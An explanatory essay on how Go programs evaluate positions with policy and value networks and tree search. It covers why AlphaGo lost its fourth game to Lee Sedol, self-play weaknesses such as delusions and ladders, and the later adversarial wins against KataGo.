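# Blind spots in learned Go evaluation, from AlphaGo's fourth game to the attacks on KataGo

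## How a Go program judges a position

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, each trying to control more of the board than the other. A chess program beat the human world champion in 1997, but no program beat a professional Go player on the full board without a handicap until October 2015, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo won all five games against the European champion, Fan Hui. Like AlphaGo, the strongest Go programs since then judge positions with neural networks, which are functions with millions of numbers that training adjusts to fit examples from games.

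Go programs now play far better than any person, but they still make some mistakes that a human amateur would avoid. AlphaGo misjudged a position in the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 and lost the game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, but loses to human amateurs. Understanding how this can happen requires some knowledge of the rules of Go and how the programs pick a move.

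### The rules

Go has several rule sets, which differ mostly in how players count the score. The programs AlphaZero and KataGo trained under versions of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* sets out in ten short lines. The British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* notes that people rarely play by these rules, but the rules suit a computer because they leave nothing to the players' judgement.

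The board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines with 361 crossing points. Black starts. On each turn a player puts a stone on an empty point or passes. Stones never move once placed, though the opponent can capture them.

A liberty is an empty point next to a stone along a line, not diagonally. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share all their liberties. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the group and removes all its stones. Enemy stones come off before the mover's own, so a player may put a stone where it has no liberties if it captures something.

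If White surrounds a black group that encloses a single empty point, called an eye, White can fill the liberties outside and then play in the eye to capture the group. A group with two separate eyes is alive, because a white stone in one eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing while the other eye stayed open. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is dead, and the players usually leave it on the board because both can see that it would be captured. KataGo's code contains a stricter category, pass-alive, for groups that the opponent could not capture even with any number of moves in a row. In a standoff called seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones, so both sides stay away and both groups live.

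Capturing races decide many games. In a capturing race, two neighbouring enemy groups are each cut off, neither has two eyes, and each player tries to fill the other's liberties first. If the groups share no liberties, the player to move wins if their group has at least as many liberties as the enemy's, and otherwise loses. An error of one liberty in the count can therefore reverse the result and change which group is captured. Losing 40 stones moves the final margin by 80 points, since one player loses 40 points and the other gains 40. Later sections discuss races that involve a cyclic group, which is a group that forms a large ring around other stones.

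A ko is a shape in which one player captures a single stone and the opponent could immediately capture the capturing stone, restoring the previous position. The Tromp-Taylor rules prevent endless recapturing by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board, a rule known as positional superko. A player who wants to retake a ko must first play elsewhere, preferably with a threat that the opponent has to answer, so a fight in one corner can depend on threats in the opposite corner.

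The game ends when both players pass in succession. Under area scoring, each player then scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point in a region bordered only by their stones. White usually receives a bonus of around 7.5 points, called komi, because Black moves first. The weaker player may also start with several extra stones as a handicap.

A program that uses area scoring under the strict Tromp-Taylor rules counts dead stones as if they were alive unless they have been captured. Suppose White has surrounded 20 points in a corner, with one hopeless black stone among them. Two human players would agree that the stone is dead and remove it. Under the strict rules, the stone earns Black a point, and the 19 empty points count for neither player because they connect to both colours. White therefore has to capture the stone before passing. Wang and colleagues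 explain that the version of the rules used to train KataGo removes such stones automatically, but only where the groups around them are pass-alive.

### Policy and value networks

A Go program can't follow every line of play to the end, which would let it play perfectly, because there are too many. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 moves per game, which makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ sequences. A program must therefore stop partway and estimate who is winning. For chess, programmers wrote the rules for that estimate by hand. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody managed to write good ones for Go, so the programs had to learn them from games.

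AlphaGo split the work between two kinds of network. A policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing. A value network takes a position and returns one number, an estimate of who will win, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. (AlphaGo resigned when the value of its best move fell below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.)

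The policy network learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs on the KGS server, and predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. DeepMind then trained a copy of it to win more games by playing against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind first trained the value network on complete human games, but the network memorised their results and did much worse on new games, with a mean squared error of 0.37 against 0.19 on the games it had seen. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so a whole game carries little more information about winning than one position does. DeepMind therefore trained the value network on 30 million new positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network had played against itself. The error was then almost the same on new games (0.234) as on the training games (0.226).

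Strictly speaking, a value network trained in this way does not estimate who would win with perfect play. It estimates who would win if both sides went on playing like the policy that produced the training games. Silver and colleagues write this as a pair of approximations:

v_θ(s) ≈ v^p(s) ≈ v*(s)

Here s is the position, v_θ is the network's output, v^p is the average result when both sides follow the training policy p, and v* is the result under perfect play. More training data can bring v_θ closer to v^p, but it does not narrow the gap between v^p and v*. If both copies of a program overlook the same capture, the game ends with the wrong winner, and the network learns that result as correct.

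### Tree search

Neither network plays a move directly in a serious game. The program first runs a tree search, which explores likely continuations and averages the evaluations of the positions it reaches. One pass of the search is a visit, and it goes like this:

1. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree of moves it has already examined, and at every position it takes the move with the highest score under the formula below.
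2. When it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position and runs the networks on it.
3. It carries the new evaluation back up the path and updates the average value and the visit count of each move along the way.

The program repeats this hundreds or thousands of times and then, in match play, plays the move with the most visits. AlphaGo's designers preferred the visit count to the highest average value because a few outliers affect it less.

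The score of a move during the walk is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average evaluation of all positions the search has reached through this move, from the viewpoint of the player choosing. P is the probability the policy network gives the move. N is the number of visits so far to all moves from this position, and n is the number of visits to this move. The constant c sets how much the search explores; KataGo used 1.1 in 2019. The term after the plus sign is a bonus for moves with a high policy probability and few visits, and it shrinks as n grows.

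This example has three moves, with c = 1 and Q as a winning probability between 0 and 1. Each Q stays fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. The policy network gives move A the highest probability, but B is slightly better. After one visit to each move, N is 3 and the scores are 1.02 for A, 0.86 for B and 0.59 for C, so the next visit goes to A. After that visit, A and B both score 0.90, and B steadily gains from then on.

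| Move | P | Q | Visits out of 100 | Visits out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.50 | 38 | 159 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.60 | 56 | 715 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.50 | 6 | 26 |

If all three moves had had the same Q, the visits would have split roughly 60, 30 and 10 in every hundred, in proportion to P. The search balances the value estimates against the policy network's probabilities, which carry less weight as visits accumulate. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) proves that the rule approximates the solution of an optimisation problem that rewards high value and penalises distance from the policy network's probabilities.

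The search can take a very long time to try a move with a tiny P. An unvisited move has no average yet, so the program gives it a provisional Q. With the settings published in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, this value ends up about 0.2 below the position's current average once the search has tried most of the plausible moves. If P is one in a thousand, the bonus makes up that difference only when 1.1 × 0.001 × √N exceeds 0.2, so the search does not try the move until the position has had around 33,000 visits, however good the move is.

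### How AlphaGo mixed two evaluations

AlphaGo did not rely on its value network alone. For each new position in the tree it also played a fast game to the end, called a rollout, and combined the two results:

V = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z

In this formula, v is the value network's output, z is the result of the rollout (+1 or −1), and λ is the weight on the rollout. If the network gives 0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss, then with λ = 0.5 the position's value is −0.3. A single rollout is very noisy, so the method depends on averaging many of them.

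The rollouts used a crude policy that chose moves by matching small patterns. It took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network, but predicted human moves only 24% of the time. Each rollout continued until the board was full enough to count the score exactly. In DeepMind's tests, the version with λ = 0.5 won at least 95% of its games against versions with other mixtures, including the value network alone and rollouts alone. Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that the two methods complement each other, which seems right on average over ordinary games. In any one position, though, even correct rollouts only halve the network's error when the two are weighted equally, and where survival depends on one exact sequence of moves, the rollouts will often miss it too.

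### Self-play training and KataGo

DeepMind's next programs dropped both the human games and the rollouts. AlphaGo Zero learned Go purely by playing itself, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. A single network now has both outputs, policy and value. It starts with random numbers and plays games against itself, with a tree search of 800 visits behind every move. Each position from those games then supplies two lessons. The value output v moves towards the final result z of the game. The policy output p moves towards π, the shares of the visits that the search gave to each move. In symbols, training reduces

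(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

where the sum runs over all moves a, plus a small penalty that keeps the network's numbers from growing large. The improved network plays the next games, and so on. For Go, AlphaZero went through 21 million games in 34 hours on thousands of specialised chips.

The loop works because the search usually plays better than the policy network alone. The network improves by copying the search, and the next search then uses the stronger network. The policy output gets a detailed target at each recorded move, but the value output gets much less information because a whole game yields only one win or loss. Wu describes this as the main shortage of data in the method. KataGo reduces the shortage by also training the network to predict the final score and the final owner of each point on the board. When a game goes wrong in one corner, the ownership targets show where the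 network's error was.

During training, these programs add random noise to the policy probabilities at the start of each search so that they don't always repeat the same moves. In KataGo, the noise makes up a quarter of the total. It makes the programs try some moves they would otherwise neglect, but both players are still the same program with the same tendencies.

KataGo is an open-source program that David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, released in 2019. It follows the AlphaZero recipe, with changes that cut the computation needed about fiftyfold against comparable projects, and many players use it to study their own games. Since November 2020 volunteers have lent their machines to a shared training run, which had produced about 106 million games by November 2026. According to KataGo's training site, the main run switched in August 2026 to transformers, the network design behind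 large language models. Wang and colleagues estimated that the best network of 2022 played like a weak professional without search and passed the best humans at somewhere above 128 visits per move. At 512 visits they put it more than 600 Elo points above the world's top-ranked player, a lead that corresponds to about 97 expected wins in 100 games. The Elo estimate comes from a chain of matches between programs and assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the strongest professional, won an official match against KataGo by two games to one, with a two-stone handicap and extra time. He received these advantages because, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), humans cannot compete with the top programs on even terms.

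### Blind spots

A network trained by self-play learns almost entirely from positions that arise when two copies of the same program play each other. A position unlike those is out-of-distribution, though this is a matter of degree. Almost every Go position after the opening is new in that exactly those stones have never been on a board before, but the networks handle most of them very well because the shapes and fights resemble thousands of others. They start to have difficulty when the game depends on something that rarely mattered in training, such as the liberties of an unusual group.

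A blind spot is a class of positions that a network misjudges in the same direction and for the same reason. Out-of-distribution positions are the natural place to look for one, but a network may judge them well. It may also have a blind spot in familiar positions, if both copies of the network made the same mistake when playing each other in training and the recorded results never exposed it.

Tree search averages the network's evaluations of many positions, which reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Silver and colleagues argue in the AlphaZero paper that averaging suits neural networks because their errors "tend to cancel out when evaluating a large subtree". Traditional chess programs instead assume the best reply at every step, so the single largest error can pass straight up to the move they are choosing. The argument for averaging holds for errors that are independent of one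 another. If the search averages k positions, the network's error in each can be written as b + e, where b is the same every time and e varies at random around zero with a typical size σ. The average error is then b, give or take σ/√k. With σ = 0.1 and a hundred positions, the random part falls to 0.01, but a b of 0.3 stays at 0.3 however many positions the search averages.

AlphaGo also averaged over different orientations of the board. A Go position has the same value in all eight orientations, so the program rotated or reflected the board at random before each evaluation. This averages out errors that depend on the orientation, but not a misreading that occurs in all eight.

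Search can still correct a systematic error if it gets beyond the positions that the network misjudges. Once a line of play reaches the capture, the network evaluates the remaining position correctly, and the search begins to pass that value back to earlier positions. But the capture is hard to reach, because inside a blind spot the value network gives every move nearly the same wrong value. Q then barely distinguishes between the moves, so visits follow the policy network's probabilities. If the attacker needs three moves to bring about the capture and the policy network gives each of them 5%, at most about one visit in 8,000 follows that line, even if the defender's replies are certain.

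## AlphaGo's defeat in its fourth game against Lee Sedol, March 2016

Between 9 and 15 March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's running report on the match, gives the terms as Chinese rules, a komi of 7.5 points, and two hours for each player followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds. AlphaGo won the first three games, which settled the match, and lost the fourth on 13 March. For several moves after its decisive mistake in that game, its value network still gave it a clear advantage. DeepMind released the network's estimates almost at once, but the cause is less certain than later accounts often suggest.

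### The game

AlphaGo played Black, and the first 11 moves repeated those of the second game. Lee then took territory in the corners and along the edges, while AlphaGo built up strength at the top and in the centre. Go players call Lee's strategy amashi, in which a player takes secure points first and later invades the opponent's large unfinished area. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, which draws on commentary by David Ormerod and the professional An Younggil, Lee apparently wanted an all-or-nothing fight because AlphaGo was good at collecting small gains.

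Lee entered the top area with move 40. AlphaGo gave up four stones elsewhere to gain the initiative, and it answered Lee's probing moves from 72 to 76 without a mistake. By then commentators had begun to think Lee's game was lost.

At move 78 Lee placed a white stone at L11 (column L, 11th row from the bottom), a wedge between two black stones just above the middle of the board. The Chinese professional Gu Li had not foreseen the move and called it divine. AlphaGo answered at K10, the centre point. Lee played a strong move at 82, and his stones in the centre eventually broke out.

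AlphaGo's moves 83 and 85 were reasonable, but it played a run of very bad moves from 87 to 101, and Lee was ahead by move 92. Black's move 105 was, in An's view, the final losing move. AlphaGo played well again in local fighting between moves 131 and 141, but it could not catch up and resigned after move 180. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo*, DeepMind had set the program for this match to resign when its winning chance fell below 20%, not the 10% described in DeepMind's 2016 paper.

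Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo had made its mistake at move 79 but had only realised it at around move 87. He then explained, as NPR (2016) reported, that he meant the value network's output was about 70% at move 79 and "dived on move 87". AlphaGo therefore chose moves 79, 81, 83 and 85 before the estimate collapsed.

The bad moves from 87 onwards look like a different kind of failure. Ormerod described them as typical of programs that use Monte Carlo search. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin, so it would prefer a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half to an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. This suits a program that is ahead, but when it is behind, all the sound moves have similarly low values, and a move that works only if the opponent blunders can be rated slightly higher. This probably explains much of what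 AlphaGo did after move 87. Its estimate of its winning chances had fallen by then, so any blind spot must lie in the earlier moves.

### Whether the wedge worked

Michael Redmond, a nine-dan professional who commentated on the match in English, called move 78 brilliant on the day and said it had enabled Lee to win. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that by the next morning Redmond had reviewed the game carefully and was convinced that the move did not work, although it had somehow led AlphaGo into a fatal mistake. Members of the DeepMind team had gone over the key points with him after the game and again at breakfast, and were still trying to understand what had happened.

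Amateurs had started looking for a refutation on the day of the game. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, apetresc (2016) asked about Black playing L10, directly below the wedge, instead of AlphaGo's K10. White might then have nothing better than a ko to keep the centre stones alive, and would probably lose it because Black had many threats nearby. Later in the thread, Solomon and Kirby agreed that L10 would have been the stronger reply. Solomon still thought the wedge was Lee's best move, since White was behind and it led to the most complicated fight. Another contributor pointed out that An had said he did not see L10 while watching the game.

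Later computer analysis supports Redmond's conclusion. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review on a website that analyses games with KataGo, shows that KataGo still rated Black comfortably ahead after the wedge. KataGo also learned from self-play and could in principle share a mistake with AlphaGo, but its evaluation here matches the conclusions of a professional and several amateurs who worked through the moves themselves.

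If they are right, AlphaGo's value network may have judged the wedge correctly. Black still had a good game after move 78, so an estimate of around 70% could have been about right until AlphaGo answered at K10. Its only error would then have been to rate the fight after K10 too highly compared with the fight after L10.

The size of the error is also uncertain. Hassabis placed the mistake at move 79, while the commentary behind the Wikipedia account puts Lee ahead only at move 92, after AlphaGo had played several bad moves. On that view, K10 may have turned a clear advantage into a roughly even game, which AlphaGo then lost through later mistakes. An estimate of 70% would still be too high for an even game, but less wrong than for a lost one.

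### A move that the search hardly visits

The best-known explanation concerns the policy network, which assigns probabilities to moves. *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's page about the program, puts the chance of move 78 being played at 1 in 10,000. The page does not name the network that produced this figure, but it was almost certainly the policy network. One contributor to the forum thread remembered Hassabis giving a similar number in an interview.

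Under the selection formula from the previous section, a move with such a small probability can go unvisited for a very long time. The following example is illustrative and does not reconstruct AlphaGo's search. It is White's turn after move 77, c is 1, and Q is White's chance of winning. White's one expected move has P = 0.6 and Q = 0.30, and it has received every visit so far. The wedge has P = 0.0001 and, because it is unvisited, a provisional Q of 0.20.

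| Visits so far | Score of the expected move | Score of the wedge |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.306 | 0.210 |
| 250,000 | 0.301 | 0.250 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.301 | 0.300 |

The search first visits the wedge after about 1,012,000 visits to the position. If P were ten times as large, this would happen after only about 11,000 visits, because the number needed is roughly proportional to the square of 1/P.

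The value network's estimate then determines how soon the search returns to the wedge. If the network gives White a 50% chance of winning after the wedge, the move's score jumps to about 0.55 and the next visits all go there. If it gives 20%, the wedge doesn't get a second visit until the search has made about four million visits. A low probability can therefore delay the discovery of a good move, but the search keeps neglecting the move only if its value is also low.

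Leela Zero, an open-source program, similarly neglected the wedge when an amateur ran it on the position before move 78, never exploring the move in about five million playouts. But if the wedge fails against the best reply, ignoring it does not hurt a program that finds that reply once the wedge is played.

AlphaGo did not find it, and the policy network's low probability for move 78 does not easily explain why. Once Lee had played the wedge, AlphaGo searched from the position with that stone on the board, and the probability of move 78 no longer entered the formula. AlphaGo may have lost a head start, because a program of this kind can keep the part of its tree that follows the opponent's actual move, and here that part would have been nearly empty. A chart in the forum thread showed that AlphaGo spent about a minute on move 79, its usual time, where a surprised human would probably have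 thought for longer. The contributor who posted the chart doubted that extra time would have helped, because the estimate did not fall until move 87. AlphaGo could also have detected the problem in its new searches at moves 81, 83 and 85.

Move 37 of the second game is another reason for doubt. Google DeepMind's page gives it the same 1 in 10,000 chance, yet AlphaGo itself played the move. Its search could evidently select a move despite a tiny probability if the evaluations favoured it.

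Ormerod suggested soon after the game that the tree search had pruned an important line of play, leaving it "off the search radar". The search formula only delays examining a move and never rules it out, but in a match with limited time the difference may not matter. The search could also have neglected White's later moves, such as 82, or Black's reply at L10, but this is a guess, because DeepMind's 1 in 10,000 figure applies only to move 78.

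### Depth and the value network

A horizon effect occurs when a search stops before reaching the consequences of a move. In this game AlphaGo's estimate fell eight moves after the mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the search at move 79 always chose Black's replies from the game, but gave White's actual move a fifth of the visits at each of moves 80, 82, 84 and 86. Only one visit in 625 would then follow the line to its end. If those visits returned a 30% chance for Black and all the others returned 70%, the average for K10 would be 69.9%. The example shows how little a correct evaluation at the end of a long line can change the average at the start.

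The example also works only if the value network is wrong at every earlier point on the line. If the network had evaluated the danger correctly at move 80, the search would have had to look only one move ahead. How far a search must look depends on where the network's evaluations become accurate, so "too deep" and "misjudged by the value network" are hardly competing explanations.

AlphaGo also evaluated positions using rollouts, fast games played to the end. The rollouts did not prevent the mistake, but Hassabis's figures cover only the value network, so they do not show how the rollouts assessed the fight.

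Hassabis's figures make the value network's error the best-supported explanation. If move 79 was the mistake he said it was, the figures show that the network overrated Black's chances after K10. They do not explain why the network misjudged this fight when it had judged so many others correctly.

An ordinary programming error seems unlikely to have caused the defeat. *Where does AlphaGo go now?* (Hurley, 2025) reports that David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, cancelled the team's plans for the following day so that they could look for bugs, but they found none. Ioannis Antonoglou, another team member, told Hurley that the bug was Lee's clever move.

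### Aja Huang's explanation

Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's main developers, had placed its stones on the board in Seoul. On 29 June 2016 he lectured at a conference on computer games in Leiden, in the Netherlands. Leiden University's *The power of AlphaGo is in the use of neural networks* (2016) describes the conference's setting. Retellings have muddled what he said about the fourth game. A value network does not estimate how likely a move is, yet Wikipedia's article on AlphaGo has him explaining that the value network did not rate move 78 as the most likely move, and that the policy network therefore failed to guide the program afterwards.

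A Go forum discussion started by wineandgolover (2016), *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, contains a summary of the lecture video that includes the text of Huang's slide. Huang listed two possible causes, each with a question mark: a horizon effect ("too deep in the tree") and a weakness of the value network ("too few similar positions in the training set"). At the end of the slide, he wrote that the latest version had fixed the problem.

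The second suggestion amounts to saying that the position was out-of-distribution. It deserves some weight because Huang knew the system and its data, but the question mark indicates that he offered it as a hypothesis. The slide contained no count of similar training positions and no definition of "similar", which is hard to define in Go because a few distant stones can change the result of a fight.

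The probability of 1 in 10,000 supports the hypothesis only indirectly. If the policy networks that generated the training games hardly ever played such wedges, positions that follow them should be rare in the training data. But in the method described in DeepMind's 2016 paper, each game included one random legal move just before the position kept for training the value network. A random choice among about 250 legal moves would produce a particular wedge far more often than once in 10,000 times. The version that played Lee had newer networks and may have been trained differently.

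The training data could also have contained relevant positions with misleading results. After the random move, the policy network played out the rest of the game for both sides without search. In a fight that depends on a few exact moves, both sides might miss the right continuation, and the value network would then learn from the result of a badly played fight. A network trained this way could misjudge the fight after K10 even if it had seen thousands like it.

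To separate the two causes, DeepMind would have had to search the training set for comparable fights, or train one network with extra examples of such fights and another with the existing examples relabeled using results from better play. Without such a test, it is a reasonable inference from Huang's remark and the low probability of move 78 that the fourth game was an out-of-distribution failure. The evidence that the value network was overconfident after move 79 is much stronger.

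### Delusions

At the press conference after the game, Silver said that AlphaGo improved through self-play, which made it "hard to say when and where holes in its knowledge will occur". beSUCCESS also quotes him as saying that weaknesses were hard to find through internal evaluations alone, and that the team had come to Seoul because it needed a creative player's help. NPR reported that DeepMind's programmers were not strong enough at Go to find the holes themselves.

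The AlphaGo team had known about blind spots for some time before the match. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, David Silver said that in around one game in five AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, misunderstanding something about the position for tens of moves. It seemed to play far above any human except during a delusion, when the opposite was true. Before the match, the team members held up fingers to show how many games they expected AlphaGo to win, and Silver held up four, based on this rate.

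His prediction came true with a fair amount of luck. If each game had an independent 20% chance of a delusion, the chance of exactly one in five games was 41%, and the chance of none was 33%. The 20% rate is still the most informative number that DeepMind staff have given about AlphaGo's reliability at the time, because it means that the fourth game, despite Lee's exceptional wedge, was an example of a known and fairly common failure.

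Even AlphaGo's developers found it difficult to recognise a delusion. In the fifth game AlphaGo, playing White, let a group of its stones die with the exchange of moves 58 and 59, and the team believed it was watching another delusion. *Game 5*, Fan Hui's commentary for DeepMind (Fan, 2016), reports that AlphaGo's data showed no such confusion. Its estimated chance of winning barely moved when the stones died, then climbed above 70% by move 68 and reached 92% at move 144, and AlphaGo won. Silver recalled that the team accepted the estimate only in the last few moves. He concluded that designers should trust a system once it can judge better than they can. That is hard to reconcile with the fourth game. An estimate of about 70% had been wrong at move 79 of that game, and a similar figure was apparently right two days later, so the team could not tell from the estimate alone whether AlphaGo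 was deluded.

In his June lecture, Huang reported that the current AlphaGo played correctly after move 78. The person who summarised the video understood that DeepMind had mostly just trained the program further, with no special fix for this position. After the lecture, an audience member asked how many similar weaknesses the network still had. Correct play in this one position could not answer that question, because further training might have changed little beyond how the network judged this fight.

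Later results are better evidence. Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, an updated version, AlphaGo Master, played 60 online games against professionals and won them all. If delusions had still occurred in one game in five and each had lost the game, the chance of 60 straight wins would have been less than one in 600,000. So either delusions had become much rarer or these opponents could no longer exploit them. Sixty straight wins are still compatible with a losing rate of up to about 5%, at the 95% confidence level. Nearly all the games were played at 20 or 30 seconds a move, which left the professionals little time to look for moves like the wedge.

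Silver attributed the improvement to more reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own play. He said the errors came partly from the human games that AlphaGo had started with and partly from the search and the learning algorithm. *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, an article on Chess.com, quotes his argument that a complex system has to be able to correct its own errors. If a program rates its position as winning and then loses, the result exposes the mistake, and the next round of training can reduce it. Silver applied the same reasoning to a program that starts from random play, and this became the basis of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

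The argument applies only to mistakes that made the program lose games during training, not to those that both sides share. The interviewer asked Silver whether correcting some errors might introduce new ones. Silver agreed that it does, but said that in a two-player game like Go, continued self-improvement would still lead to perfect play if the program could represent every position separately, as in an enormous table.

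No Go program can store a separate value for every position, because there are about 10¹⁷⁰ of them by Silver's own estimate. A network has to evaluate them all with the same set of numbers, so a change that corrects its evaluation of one kind of fight can alter its evaluation of another. The guarantee for a table with a separate entry for each position therefore does not carry over to the network. Silver also made the testable prediction that an AlphaZero trained with much more computing power would beat the earlier one 100 games to none, and would lose to a later one by the same score. Such scores measure progress against the program's own predecessors, which may have the same blind spots and so never exploit them.

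DeepMind has said little more about the fourth game since. In *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay published on 10 March 2026 for the match's tenth anniversary, Hassabis (2026) presents move 37 as the match's defining moment and does not mention the fourth game.

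## Self-play and its known weaknesses, 2017 to 2021

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol suggested that self-play could cure delusions. AlphaGo Zero had used no human games, so it could not have inherited human misjudgements, and its training opponent was always as strong as itself. Silver argued that training would correct the mistakes that such an opponent could punish. Wang and colleagues, who later attacked KataGo, expected self-play to have already found the easily discovered exploits. They also pointed to image classifiers, which become somewhat harder to fool when trained on images altered to fool them.

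Theory supported the expectation too. Under idealised conditions, self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

### Exploitability and non-transitivity

Exploitability is how much the best possible opponent of a fixed player would gain over what perfect play allows. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, then

exploitability(π) = u(b, π) − v*

Here π is the fixed player's strategy, and b is the best response, the opponent's strategy that does best against π. The opponent's average result is u(b, π) when it plays b against π and v* when both sides play perfectly.

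In rock-paper-scissors, v* is 0. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins every round. If the player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, that opponent still wins 0.25 per round on average. Only an equal mixture of all three has an exploitability of 0.

The exact figure is less useful for Go. The game has no chance, no hidden information and, with a komi of 7.5 points, no draws, so one colour always wins under perfect play. If a program always plays the same move in the same position and has each colour in half its games, its exploitability is either 1 or 0. It is 1 if any sequence of moves beats the program when it has the winning colour, because the best response repeats that sequence every time. Otherwise it is 0. No program plays perfectly on the full board, so the exploitability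 is almost certainly 1 for all of them. In practice, it matters more how hard the winning moves are to find, so Wang and colleagues measured the computing time that their attack needed as well as its win rate. By win rate alone, training KataGo for longer would have counted as an attack on KataGo.

A game is non-transitive if A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, as with paper, rock and scissors. The simplest kind of self-play fails in such a game. Suppose a program starts with rock and each new version learns only to beat the one before. It moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats its predecessor in every round, but the exploitability stays at 1. A series of 100–0 wins over earlier versions, like the one Silver predicted for AlphaZero, could therefore come from a program that was cycling through the same strategies.

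Fictitious play, a method from 1951, solves this problem by having each player choose the best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. In rock-paper-scissors, the players still switch between moves, but they repeat each move for longer and longer before switching, and their average play approaches one third for each move. In any finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the averages converge to unexploitable strategies.

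Real training violates several assumptions of this result. Fictitious play requires an exact best response at every step, whereas a Go program adjusts its network towards the results of a limited search, which may never try the move that punishes a mistake. Fictitious play also responds to the full history of play, but Go programs learn mostly from recent games. By the end of KataGo's main run in 2019, Wu was drawing training positions from the latest 22 million of the roughly 241 million the run had produced. A network can lose a skill that recent games no longer require. It also can't store a separate answer for each position, as the previous section explained.

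Training may instead settle in a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either side but a very different opponent would still win.

In Go, unlike rock-paper-scissors, nothing is hidden, so a single fixed strategy can be perfect and players don't have to keep mixing different ones. That leaves open whether programs near the top of the game still beat each other in cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

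### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argued that cycles matter less at high levels of skill. They pictured a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how much the strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is widest somewhere in the middle, where players of equal skill have many different styles, and it narrows again towards perfect play.

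If this is right, a program that is already strong needs few different training partners, and perhaps only itself. Tree search helps because it starts the program at a higher level of skill.

Czarnecki and colleagues support their claim about the wide part with a proof that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their construction, each player fills one half of the board, and the order of the stones encodes the player's strategy. Once the players have identified each other's strategies, the one meant to lose that pairing can resign. Nobody would play like this, and the proof does not establish anything about strong players.

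The narrowing towards the top is a hypothesis, which they tested on small games, including Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each board game, they generated about 1,000 players by varying the depth and random choices of standard search programs, and found the most cycling at middling skill. *JiangJun* (2023) reported the same shape in over 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from an online platform, and gave an example of a cycle among successive versions of an AlphaZero-style xiangqi program.

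These samples were poorly suited to finding an opponent that beats one strong player and loses to almost everyone else. Such an opponent would rank low on any general scale, and a survey of ordinary players would be unlikely to include it. Czarnecki and colleagues warned of a related risk, that a learning algorithm that only has to beat certain opponents may find a strategy that does so but is otherwise very weak. Their examples include the exploits that people found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. So the spinning top was a reasonable argument that strong programs rarely form cycles with one another, but it gave little reason to think that nothing weaker could beat them.

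### Ladders and the flying dagger

Go programmers already knew of errors that self-play had not removed. The most familiar involves the ladder, often the first tactic a beginner learns.

A ladder begins when a group has one liberty left. The defender can only save it by adding a stone, which gives the group two liberties. The attacker fills one of them, and the group is again one move from capture. This pattern repeats diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves. If the ladder runs into the edge of the board or the attacker's stones, the attacker captures the whole group. If it reaches one of the defender's stones, even a single stone in the opposite corner, the group escapes and the attacker's position is usually ruined.

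People read ladders easily because each side has only one sensible move at every turn. A tree search can still struggle with a long ladder. If it continues the ladder on 90% of its visits at each of 40 moves, only about 1.5% of the visits reach the end. The search's average evaluation then depends mostly on the value network's predictions for positions along the way.

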